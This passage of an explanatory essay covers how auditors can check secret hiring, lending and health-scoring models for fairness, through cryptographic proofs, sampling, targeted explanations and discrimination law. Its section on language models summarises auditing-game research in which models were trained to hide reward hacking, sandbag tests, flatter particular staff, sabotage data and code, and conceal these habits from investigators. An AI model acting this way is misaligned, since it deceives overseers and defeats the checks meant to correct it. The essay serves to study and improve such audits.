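Verma and colleagues also ran experiments with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and with neural networks. The gap always grew by less than the theoretical bound, because these types of model cannot produce every pattern of decisions. Checking more cases reduced the possible growth further but did not eliminate it. Choosing cases close to the model's cut-off worked better than choosing at random, especially for neural networks, so the choice of cases can matter when a model's flexibility is limited.

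### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor that already knows the right answer for some cases can check the hiring tool's accuracy as well as count its selections. For example, the auditor might hold records of past employees that show who reached the sales quota. In the earlier audit, the tool was correct for 802 of the 1,000 applicants. If the tool's answers in a later audit match the auditor's records only 65% of the time, the auditor has reason to ask whether those answers come from the product on sale.

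*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines when a regulator's prior knowledge protects an audit from manipulation. It shows that the regulator should not rely on a public data set, because the developer can consult it too. It then sets out the conditions under which private knowledge of the correct answers can prevent manipulation, and measures on two standard data sets how much unfairness could still go undetected.

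A secret objective weakens this defence because the auditor does not know which outcome the tool should predict accurately. A tool trained to predict two-year retention might disagree with sales records for innocent reasons. The auditor could ask the developer to state an accuracy level on some outcome in advance, but this would reveal part of the objective.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose to hide the auditor's questions instead. Their method has three steps:

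1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large candidate set of cases that represents the people the tool will score.
2. The developer runs its model on every candidate and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor draws an audit set at random from the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without letting the developer learn which ones.

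The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it is. Suppose the developer's first four answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each entry. The developer multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching answer and adds the results, which gives an encrypted version of 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. The encryption lets the developer do this arithmetic without decrypting the list, so it never sees where the 1 was, and only the auditor can decrypt the total.

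The auditor also includes some cases for which it already knows the deployed tool's answer, perhaps because it has used the tool as an ordinary customer. If an answer in the audit differs from the known one, the auditor has caught a discrepancy. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where n is the number of answers the developer supplies, m is the number that differ from the deployed tool's, k is the number of known cases, and q is the chance that the developer cannot recognize a known case.

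Hiding the audit set raises the share m/n, because a developer that does not know which answers will count has to alter more of them to be reasonably sure of passing. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculated the effect for a developer trying to conceal half of its true gap, with q at 0.8. In the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the developer would have to alter 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit. If an audit set of the same size were hidden among 2,778 candidates, it would have to alter 156 of them, twice the share. With 50 known cases, hiding the set raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90%.

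The results for other data were less encouraging:

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Detection with 5 known cases, ordinary / hidden | Detection with 50 known cases, ordinary / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 10.7% / 20.5% | 67.9% / 90.0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.148 | 5.6% / 10.9% | 44.0% / 68.4% |
| Credit-card default, sex | 0.028 | 2.2% / 4.4% | 20.2% / 36.4% |
| Hate-speech detection, language | 0.008 | 0.2% / 0.3% | 1.5% / 2.8% |

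In the last row, the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so altering very few answers can conceal half the gap. Hiding the audit set roughly doubles the chance of detection in most rows, but an auditor with only five known cases will still usually miss the discrepancy. All these figures come from the formula, not from trials with real developers.

The method is fast. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from a database of 128 kibibytes and under four seconds from one of eight gibibytes. The method requires no change to the model and shows the auditor no more answers than an ordinary test would. But both sides know the candidate set, and Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could still adjust its answers for the whole set. If the candidates are unlike the people who later apply, passing may be weak evidence of fair treatment.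 The digest also fixes only a list of answers, so the developer can still release a new version of the model the next day.

### Sampling real decisions

The most direct evidence about the deployed tool comes from its decisions on real applicants. In *Algorithmic fairness*, Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) object to the usual practice of evaluating fairness once on a fixed data set, and propose monitoring it while a system runs. They model the decisions as a series of coin tosses whose bias may change over time. The betting test of Chugg and colleagues suits this kind of monitoring.

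An auditor with a frozen copy of the tested model can also check for substitution by drawing real decisions at random and rerunning the applications through the copy. If the deployed tool gives a different decision from the copy for 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 will include at least one such applicant about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. This check does not require data on anyone's race or sex, or on the outcome the tool predicts.

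The records may be scattered among many employers, none of which has enough applicants for a reliable audit. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, let several auditors combine their results without sharing any applications. Each sends four counts, which are the number of people tested and the number selected in each group. The pooled gap is then

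total selected in A / total tested in A − total selected in B / total tested in B

The result is the same as if one auditor had tested everyone. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would be much less reliable. In an experiment with 20 auditors and a language model that classified online comments, the middle 90% of the separate estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors had similar data and 1.81 when their data differed greatly.

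Pooling requires protection against false counts, since an auditor may have its own reasons to favour the developer. In the same experiment, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make a model with a gap of 0.23 appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore split the audit into rounds, limit how many cases each auditor can contribute per round, and give less weight to auditors whose counts are inconsistent with their own earlier reports. With this defence, moderately and very unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though models near the limit were harder to judge. The method assumes that the developer cannot distinguish the auditors' questions from ordinary use, which is plausible when the questions come from real records.

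These checks depend on honest records. If the auditor compares versions, they also depend on a trustworthy copy of the tested model, which a developer that keeps its model secret will not want to hand over. With cryptography, the developer can commit to a specific model without disclosing it.

### Three cryptographic tools

The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer runs its model file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, and gives the string to the auditor. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one, so the string binds the developer to one model. It also reveals practically nothing about the weights, provided there are too many possible models for anyone to try them all.

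A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover (here, the developer) convince a verifier (the auditor) that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The statement might be "The model with this fingerprint selects 150 people from group A and 120 from group B on this audit set." An honest developer can always prove a true statement, while a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof of a false statement that passes. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what follows from the statement. However, producing a proof often takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

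Secure multi-party computation lets two or more parties calculate something from their combined secrets and learn only the result. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. In an audit, the developer's secret is the model, and the other secret might be the applicants' race or the auditor's test cases.

### Joint computation by developer and regulator

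In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) used multi-party computation to certify a secret model when neither the developer nor the regulator may see anyone's race or sex. Each user splits this information into two numbers, neither of which reveals it alone. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 101 becomes 1. A user whose group has the code 1 picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. She sends the developer 1 − 37, which wraps around to 64. Either number alone could go with any code, but together they add up to 101, which wraps around to 1. The real protocol wraps around at 2^64.

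The developer and the regulator then jointly calculate whether the model meets the constraint, here a minimum impact ratio. Neither learns anyone's group, and the regulator does not see the model. If the model passes, the computation also produces the model's hash, which the regulator keeps.

A user who later receives a decision can ask the regulator to verify it. The developer enters its model into another joint computation, which checks the hash and reruns the user's case. If the certified model gives a different decision, the developer has been using another model. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this catches a developer only when someone challenges a decision the certified model would not have made. Suppose a replacement model wrongly rejects 100 applicants and each has a 2% chance of complaining. The chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

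The protocol requires both parties to follow its steps, though either may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. They also must not collude, because together they could reconstruct everyone's race and sex. Computing the hash adds a fraction of a second. Other operations were slow in 2018, when multiplying two ordinary decimal numbers within the protocol took more than 15 milliseconds, so the researchers used a simpler number format.

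Certification and verification cover only the outputs, and the regulator does not need to know the objective for either. Kilbertus and colleagues also offered a third service, in which the two parties jointly train a fair model. Parties to a joint computation have to agree on what they are computing, so the regulator would have to know the loss function.

Public bodies have shown some interest in the approach. xD's *Privacy-Preserving Model Auditing*, on a US government website, demonstrates a cryptographic protocol for measuring a model's performance by group when the model's owner cannot directly access the sensitive data.

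### Proving how a model was trained

Multi-party computation becomes expensive when participants may cheat. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training even an eight-layer image network this way could require five petabytes of communication and cost $450,000 in network fees. The paper's system, zkAudit, uses zero-knowledge proofs instead.

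The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and its finished weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit function, such as a comparison between two groups' selection rates. The developer applies the function to the committed data and weights and publishes the result with a second proof. Anyone can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the developer or an outside auditor. One version relies on shared random numbers that more than 75 parties helped generate, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest.

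Checking a proof takes about ten milliseconds, but proving one step of training on a single image took from 48 seconds to over five minutes, depending on the numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of proving a complete training run at as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy. They priced a demographic disparity audit at $108, but they used a data set of 1,020 flower pictures, so the figure is evidence of what the computation costs, not of how well the audit would work on people.

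Of the systems described here, zkAudit comes closest to covering the objective. It proves that the developer trained the model with a particular calculation, which includes the loss function, and a verifier has to know that calculation. The system also reveals the model's architecture. But it keeps the training data secret, including the recorded outcomes, so a verifier could confirm that the developer of the hiring tool minimized squared error without learning whether the outcome was first-year sales or two-year retention. The developer could choose to answer an audit question about the outcomes and prove that the answer was true of the committed data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that their system does not protect against manipulated training data.

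The proof of training also does not show that later decisions come from the committed model. One solution is to attach a proof to every decision, but this can be very slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that one earlier system took about four minutes per answer for a network with only 130 parameters, and that another, designed for speed, would take about nine minutes for a large image network.

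### Proving which model answered

OATH avoids most of this cost by checking a random sample of real answers after the event. It works in three phases.

In the first, the developer commits to a model and a set of test data, and proves that the demographic parity gap on that data is below a public limit. The developer can train the model however it likes, provided the model produces scores.

In the second, clients use the model. The client signs each query, the developer signs each answer, and the client sends the auditor a hash of the query and answer together. The auditor cannot read either from the hash, but the developer can no longer alter them without detection. If a dispute arises, the signatures show who was at fault.

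In the third phase, the developer proves to the auditor that the gap across all the recorded answers is below the limit. The auditor then picks ν (nu) answers at random from each group, and the developer proves that each one matches the client's hash and came from the committed model. If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The ε/2 arises because the gap is the difference between two selection rates. To change the gap by ε, the developer must change at least one group's rate by at least ε/2, which means altering at least that share of the group's records. With 3,800 checks in each group, a change of 0.01 in the gap goes undetected with a probability of about five in a billion, and a change of 0.0025 goes undetected a little less than 1% of the time. The number of checks does not have to increase with the number of clients.

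Franzese and colleagues timed the system on a laptop, using logistic regression and five standard data sets. The first phase took between 10 and 157 seconds. Each client waited about a quarter of a second for an answer. The final audit, with 7,600 checks, took about 83 minutes. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimated that the audit would take just under ten seconds per query on average.

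The guarantee holds however the developer cheats, provided that the developer, the auditor and the clients do not collude, and that the clients are real and submit truthful data. These conditions may be hard to meet in hiring, because the client would probably be the employer, and an employer and its software vendor both benefit from a clean audit. Applicants could send the hashes themselves, but only if they received the tool's decision and had the software to do so.

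The proofs concern the model's outputs and identity, so the developer can keep its whole objective secret. The auditor learns how many people from each group used the service and roughly how large the model is. The published procedure allows a separate cut-off for each group, which discrimination law may not permit. A developer could use a single cut-off instead if its model meets the limit that way.

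A revised version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), emphasizes that the certificate covers the data received while the model is in use. OATH therefore measures the gap on the people who applied, but only after they have received their decisions.

### Certifying a secret model before release

A regulator may want assurance before a tool affects anyone. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2020) presents a private test for trained models of any architecture or training process. The paper covers both test data that only the tester holds and test data that the developer knows in advance. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to convince the public that a model is fair while keeping its parameters secret.

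A developer that supplies the test data can choose cases that suit its model, but if the auditor supplies the data, the developer may suspect a bias against its model. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) generates the test data in a way that neither side can manipulate. It combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, which lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number. In a simple version, the auditor commits to a secret number, the developer announces a number, and the auditor then reveals its own. The sum of the two, wrapped around at some fixed value, is random as long as at least one party chose at random. If the developer has already committed to its model, it cannot adapt the model to the test.

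AudiFair does not need real users or their data, and the auditor does not have to trust the developer. Its proof covers the model's outputs on the test data without disclosing the model's objective. For a model made of 100 small decision trees and 10,000 test cases with ten attributes each, producing the proof took 42 seconds and checking it took two.

A certificate issued before release cannot by itself show which model an employer is using a year later. The commitment lets the auditor check this by requiring the developer to prove that a sample of real decisions came from the certified model. Each updated version of the tool needs a new commitment and a new proof. At 42 seconds per proof, a developer that updates its tool every week could certify every version.

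## What a hidden objective can still do once the constraint is met

Cryptographic proofs can tie every decision to a certified model, but they do not show that the model is fair. That depends on premise 5, that meeting the constraint is all that fairness, or the law, requires. The law has its own tests of purpose, and fairness depends in large part on how the developer uses the freedom that the constraint leaves.

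The impact ratio limits how many people the hiring tool selects from each group, but not which people. In the audit, the tool selected 120 of the 500 applicants from group B, and there are more than 10^100 ways to make that selection. One tool might select the applicants most likely to reach a sales quota, and another those most likely to accept a low salary. Both tools could have a ratio of 0.80, and an auditor who calculated only that ratio could not tell them apart.

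The arrangement is meant to leave the developer free to choose the objective, and often this does no harm. Problems arise when the developer optimizes for something other than the decision's intended goal.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

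The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to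 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues knew the training objective, which is unusual for outsiders. The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, using insurance claims and leaving out race. An accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Cost looks like a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and the demands of work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust their doctors.

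What an auditor would have concluded depends on what the auditor compared:

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Share automatically selected (approximate) | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Only the comparison of illness shows the problem with the score. An auditor who used the developer's own target would have passed it, because patients with the same score had similar costs whatever their race. Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the hospital selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. White patients' impact ratio would have been about 0.63, which suggests a bias against them under the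 four-fifths rule.

An auditor could have made that comparison without knowing the objective, given the scores and the patients' medical records. If a standard-setter had required that equally ill patients receive similar scores, the product would have failed the audit. The case therefore supports secrecy up to a point, but someone had to think of measuring illness separately from cost, which is much easier for a person who knows that the product predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs.

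Fixing the problem did require the objective. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different targets, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
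| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models predicted the others' targets reasonably well, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the Black share of the group most likely to get help was nearly twice as high under one model as under another.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the rest of the training unchanged. An auditor with black-box access could have reported the disparity but would have had to guess at its cause.

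Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9%.

### A lender that discards information

A developer can also choose an unobjectionable target and then ignore most of what would help to predict it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by postcode alone. Suppose that the bank has 2,000 applicants from two postcodes:

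| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 200 | 800 |
| Applicants from group B | 800 | 200 |
| Repayment rate of the more reliable half | 90% | 95% |
| Repayment rate of the less reliable half | 30% | 65% |
| Average repayment rate | 60% | 80% |

Within each postcode, the two groups are equally reliable. Income and payment history would show which applicants belong to which half, but the bank looks only at the postcode, so everyone in Northside scores 0.6 and everyone in Southside scores 0.8.

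This score is calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of applicants who score 0.6 repay, and 80% of those who score 0.8 do. Yet if the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.7, it rejects everyone in Northside, including 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying, and accepts 500 people in Southside with only a 65% chance. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. With the same cut-off and a score that used income and payment history, it would have approved half of each group.

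Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the strategy to redlining, the now illegal practice by which American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods. They add that, more generally, if the average applicant from a minority group would not qualify for a loan, a lender can exclude the whole group by using a score so crude that everyone in it scores near the group's average.

This bank would fail a limit on the impact ratio, because its ratio is 0.25. But it could meet that limit too, without learning anything more about its applicants, by also lending to a random 70% of people in Northside. It would then approve 940 people from group A and 760 from group B, a ratio of 0.81, and its score would still be calibrated. The bank would still turn away 150 of Northside's reliable borrowers, while lending to 350 people with only a 30% chance of repaying. About 245 of those 350 would default, most of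 them from group B.

Disclosing the loss function would not expose the bank either, because if the postcode is the only input, the average repayment rate in each postcode is the score that minimizes squared error. The fault lies in the choice of inputs, which an auditor with black-box access can discover by changing the income on an application and seeing that the score stays the same. Requiring calibration within smaller groups, such as Northside residents with clean payment records, would also reveal this, provided the auditor had those records.

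The bank's motive is harder to establish. Under its original rule, the bank makes 1,000 loans and 800 are repaid. Using all the information would raise repayments to 925 on the same number of loans, so a bank that cared only about repayment would use the extra information if it were cheap. But the bank's outputs are the same whether it is prejudiced, is careless, or finds the data too expensive to collect.

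### The same numbers with different causes

Even a test that uses everyone's actual outcome can miss an injustice. Hardt, Price and Srebro described two scenarios that call for different verdicts but have the same joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction. Any test based only on that distribution must give the same result in both.

For example, the hiring tool's audit reported the eight entries of that distribution: how many people in each group the tool selected and rejected, and how many of those selected and of those rejected would reach the quota.

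Suppose first that the tool selects people who have sold similar products before. They reach the quota more often because they know the work. Group B has fewer such people, which may raise concerns about earlier opportunities, but the tool selects for a skill the job requires.

Suppose instead that the tool selects people who play golf. Golfers reach the quota more often because the sales managers also play golf and give their golfing colleagues the best clients. The tool has learned to predict favouritism, and many of the people it rejects would sell just as much if they had the same clients. If each group has as many golfers as it had experienced salespeople in the other scenario, and the same number of them reach the quota, all eight entries are identical, as are the selection rates, the error rates and the share of selected people who succeed.

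Hardt and colleagues' result limits only tests of the joint distribution. An auditor with black-box access could still add golf to an application and see whether the score rises. That would show whether the tool rewards golf, but not why golfers sell more. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, explain that many causal models can fit the same data, so choosing among them takes experiments and expert knowledge. They add that few things are as easy to change in an experiment as a name on an application, so experiments can underestimate discrimination.

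An auditor who learned that the target was first-year sales would have a reason to ask how managers allocate clients, but only the employer could answer.

### Aiming the audit at the conflict of interest

An auditor cannot check everything a model does, so they have to choose what to check. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this choice with a principal–agent model from economics, in which a regulator (the principal) delegates a task to a lender (the agent) whose interests differ from its own.

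The lender wants the most accurate credit score. The regulator also wants accuracy, but dislikes a gap between the average scores of the majority and the minority. With y for repayment and f(x) for the score, the regulator wants to minimize

average of (y − f(x))² + λ × (average majority score − average minority score)

where λ is the weight that the regulator puts on the gap. The lender's model may be too complex for the regulator to understand in full, or the lender may want to keep it proprietary. The regulator therefore sees only a simplified description, produced by a regression that relates the scores to a handful of variables. It chooses the variables and dictates the coefficients, which say how much the score should rise or fall with each one. The lender may then use any model that matches the description.

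Blattner and colleagues proved that, if the lender minimizes squared error, its final score has two parts. The part described by the regulator's chosen variables follows the regulator's wishes, and the rest is exactly what the lender would have chosen anyway. So the regulator's influence depends on choosing the right variables.

In one example, a company oversees a manager who uses an algorithm to screen job applicants. If the company checks only how scores vary with a college degree, the manager can still have the algorithm penalize résumé gaps as heavily as they like. If such gaps are more common among women, this can put women at a disadvantage. Checking how the algorithm treats gaps would have been more useful, even if college degrees explain more of the variation in scores.

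Many explanation tools select the variables that best summarize a model's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues proved that a regulator does better with the variables that best explain the difference between the model it wants and the model the lender wants. For a regulator concerned about a racial gap, these are the variables that best predict a person's race, rather than those that best predict repayment.

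They tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They estimated each person's minority status from name and address. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict whether the person would avoid default for 24 months, and trained on 80% of the files, or about 240,000 borrowers. The regulator could see a description based on five variables. The researchers then measured results on the remaining files, assuming that the lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%:

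| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.55 | 0.101 | 0.0934 |
| Simple five-variable model only | 1.79 | 0.062 | 0.1103 |
| Any model, checked with a general-purpose tool | 0.87 | 0.046 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, checked with a targeted tool | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.1031 |

The targeted tool almost eliminated the gap in approvals, but the error was slightly larger than with the general-purpose tool. Forcing the lender to use a simple, transparent model was worse for both sides, because that model's predictions were less accurate and its approval gap was wider.

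However, the 0.04-point figure depends on the cut-off. The gap in average scores was still 0.040 under the targeted tool, about two-fifths of its original size, so a lender with a different cut-off might approve the two groups at different rates. The regulator in this set-up also knows as much about the population as the lender does and can dictate coefficients, so it has more power than an auditor who can only pass or fail a finished model.

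A second experiment concerned a regulator worried about defaults in a recession. The lender's squared error in a recession was 0.1778 without a constraint, 0.1564 with the general-purpose tool and 0.1555 with the targeted one. The general-purpose tool therefore achieved most of the improvement, and targeting reduced the error by a further 0.0009.

The regulator did not have to read the lender's code in either experiment, but it did need to know where its interests and the lender's diverged. Blattner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that suspects a hospital of overpredicting heart attacks, which would lead to costly and unnecessary tests. Such suspicions can come from contracts, prices and the way a business makes money, none of which reveals a loss function. In the health-care case, an auditor who knew that the programme was partly meant to save money would have had good reason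 to compare cost with illness.

Different priorities do not always conflict. A software vendor may want accurate predictions for patients in general, while a hospital cares only about its own patients. If the link between a patient's data and the disease is the same everywhere, and the model is flexible enough to capture it, both want the same predictions. Blattner and colleagues show that the hospital then gains nothing by restricting the vendor's model.

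### Inferring the objective from behaviour

If knowing the developer's aims would improve an audit, the auditor might try to infer them from the model's outputs. For a scoring tool, one approach is to compare the scores with several recorded outcomes. Suppose an auditor has employment records for people the hiring tool scored at about 0.7. In each group, 70% reached the sales quota, but 80% stayed for two years in group A and only 60% in group B. The scores match sales much better than retention, so sales is probably the target. The same comparison would have pointed to cost in the health-care case, where the scores tracked costs equally well for both races but did not track illness equally well.

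This approach works only if the auditor has a record of the right outcome. It also cannot recover the whole objective, because different objectives can produce the same decisions. With good enough data, a tool trained with a heavier penalty for missed salespeople would select the same people as one that estimates probabilities and applies a suitably low cut-off. That ambiguity is harmless for a fairness audit, but confusing two closely related targets is more serious, because models with similar accuracy selected very different shares of Black patients in the health-care experiments.

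Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because they can do so many things. Researchers have studied the problem through auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective or habit and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this. Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. It also cites a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

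Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger and repeatable version of the game. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

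The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. The tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. This is still black-box access, because the agent saw only outputs, but it requires more control over the input than a normal chat window allows.

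Tools for looking inside the model were less successful. On some of the easier models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession they made the agent slightly worse. One such tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

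The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the model. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time, on average across tools, when they had used examples of the behaviour followed by the stronger training against confession. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. The researchers caution that their models may even be easier to audit than real ones, because they implanted each behaviour through narrow additional training, which can leave recognizable traces. But they also expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

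Sheshadri and colleagues observed that checking a guess is easy but finding the right one is hard. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely reproduced the expected answers. A tool gave the agent clear evidence about programming problems with set inputs and outputs, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor who knew what the developer stood to gain would have better guesses to start from. For example, someone who suspected a model of flattering Anthropic's staff could claim to work there and see whether the replies changed.

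The auditor also has to test the model in the setting where the hidden behavior appears. In another blind game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company by deleting data or breaking code. The models did this when Anthropic's own staff used them, but generally not elsewhere. An auditor who tests only the standard version of a hiring tool could miss what a customized version does.

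### The case for more than black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who need to understand a system thoroughly should see much more than its outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. This makes black-box methods unreliable for finding rare failures, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the system's behaviour. Auditors using these methods also can't examine parts of a system separately. If a filter corrects a biased model's answers, for instance, they see only the corrected answers and may not learn what the model would do without the filter.

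Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Explanations an auditor derives from outputs alone are often unreliable, which matters to a rejected applicant who wants to know why.

They recommend white-box access, partly because it lets the auditor retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's methods, documentation, training data and internal test results. Outside-the-box access is more useful for checking whether a model was trained on the wrong target, because the model's weights do not record what the developer trained it to predict. It could also reveal that a lender had better data than postcodes and chose not to use it.

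In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that black-box tools did best, but they tested only particular tools used by one AI agent, and did not give the agent the training data or the developer's documents. Their results therefore do not necessarily contradict this argument. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns rare failures in large general-purpose systems. An auditor who wants only a hiring tool's selection rates does not need to find rare failures, so Cen and Alur's case for black-box access as a minimum still holds for that purpose.

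Developers can give auditors wider access without making the model public. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on a model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its weights. Auditors could also work in secure rooms, on the developer's premises or elsewhere, under legal duties of confidence like those in other industries. For a scoring tool, a regulator could start by asking the developer only for the name of the target variable, in confidence. In the health-care case, the answer would have been "cost".

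## What discrimination law asks about purposes and alternatives

Premise 5, that a model meeting the fairness constraint is lawful, is only partly true in the United States. A plaintiff can also challenge the purpose of a selection method or show that a better method exists, and selection rates are not enough to establish either. A regulator that asked the hiring tool's developer for its target variable would therefore be requesting information that an American court may need anyway.

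### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. All federal civil rights laws and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbid it. The easy cases involve a rule that explicitly mentions the characteristic. Cases are harder when the rule looks neutral. For example, an employer may have adopted a written test to keep out Hispanic applicants, and a court has to work out why the employer chose it. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the constitutional question is whether the decision-maker chose a practice because of the harm it does to a group, or merely in spite of that harm.

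Discrimination is illegal even when it is profitable. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose customers buy more from white salespeople. An algorithm trained to maximize sales would learn to prefer white applicants, because the target variable reflects customers' prejudice as well as employees' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues consider this disparate treatment even if the algorithm is never given applicants' race. The tool would nonetheless pass a four-fifths audit if it selected Black applicants at 85% of the rate for white applicants.

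A developer could also choose a target in order to discriminate. In another of their examples, a data-entry firm might measure output by the amount of data entered or by hours at work. If women work fewer hours because of duties at home, someone who wanted to exclude them could choose hours. Nobody is likely to admit this, but the firm's records might expose it. If a firm claims it trained its model on punctuality because it values punctuality most, its past performance reviews and promotions should reflect that. A plaintiff's lawyer can make this comparison only after learning what the target was.

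### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A practice can also be unlawful because of its effects. Disparate impact claims concern neutral practices that harm one group disproportionately without adequate justification, and plaintiffs can bring them under the federal statutes on employment, lending and housing. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a case as having three steps, which would apply to the hiring tool as follows:

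| Step | Who must show it | Claim about the hiring tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Plaintiff | It selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B | Decisions and group membership |
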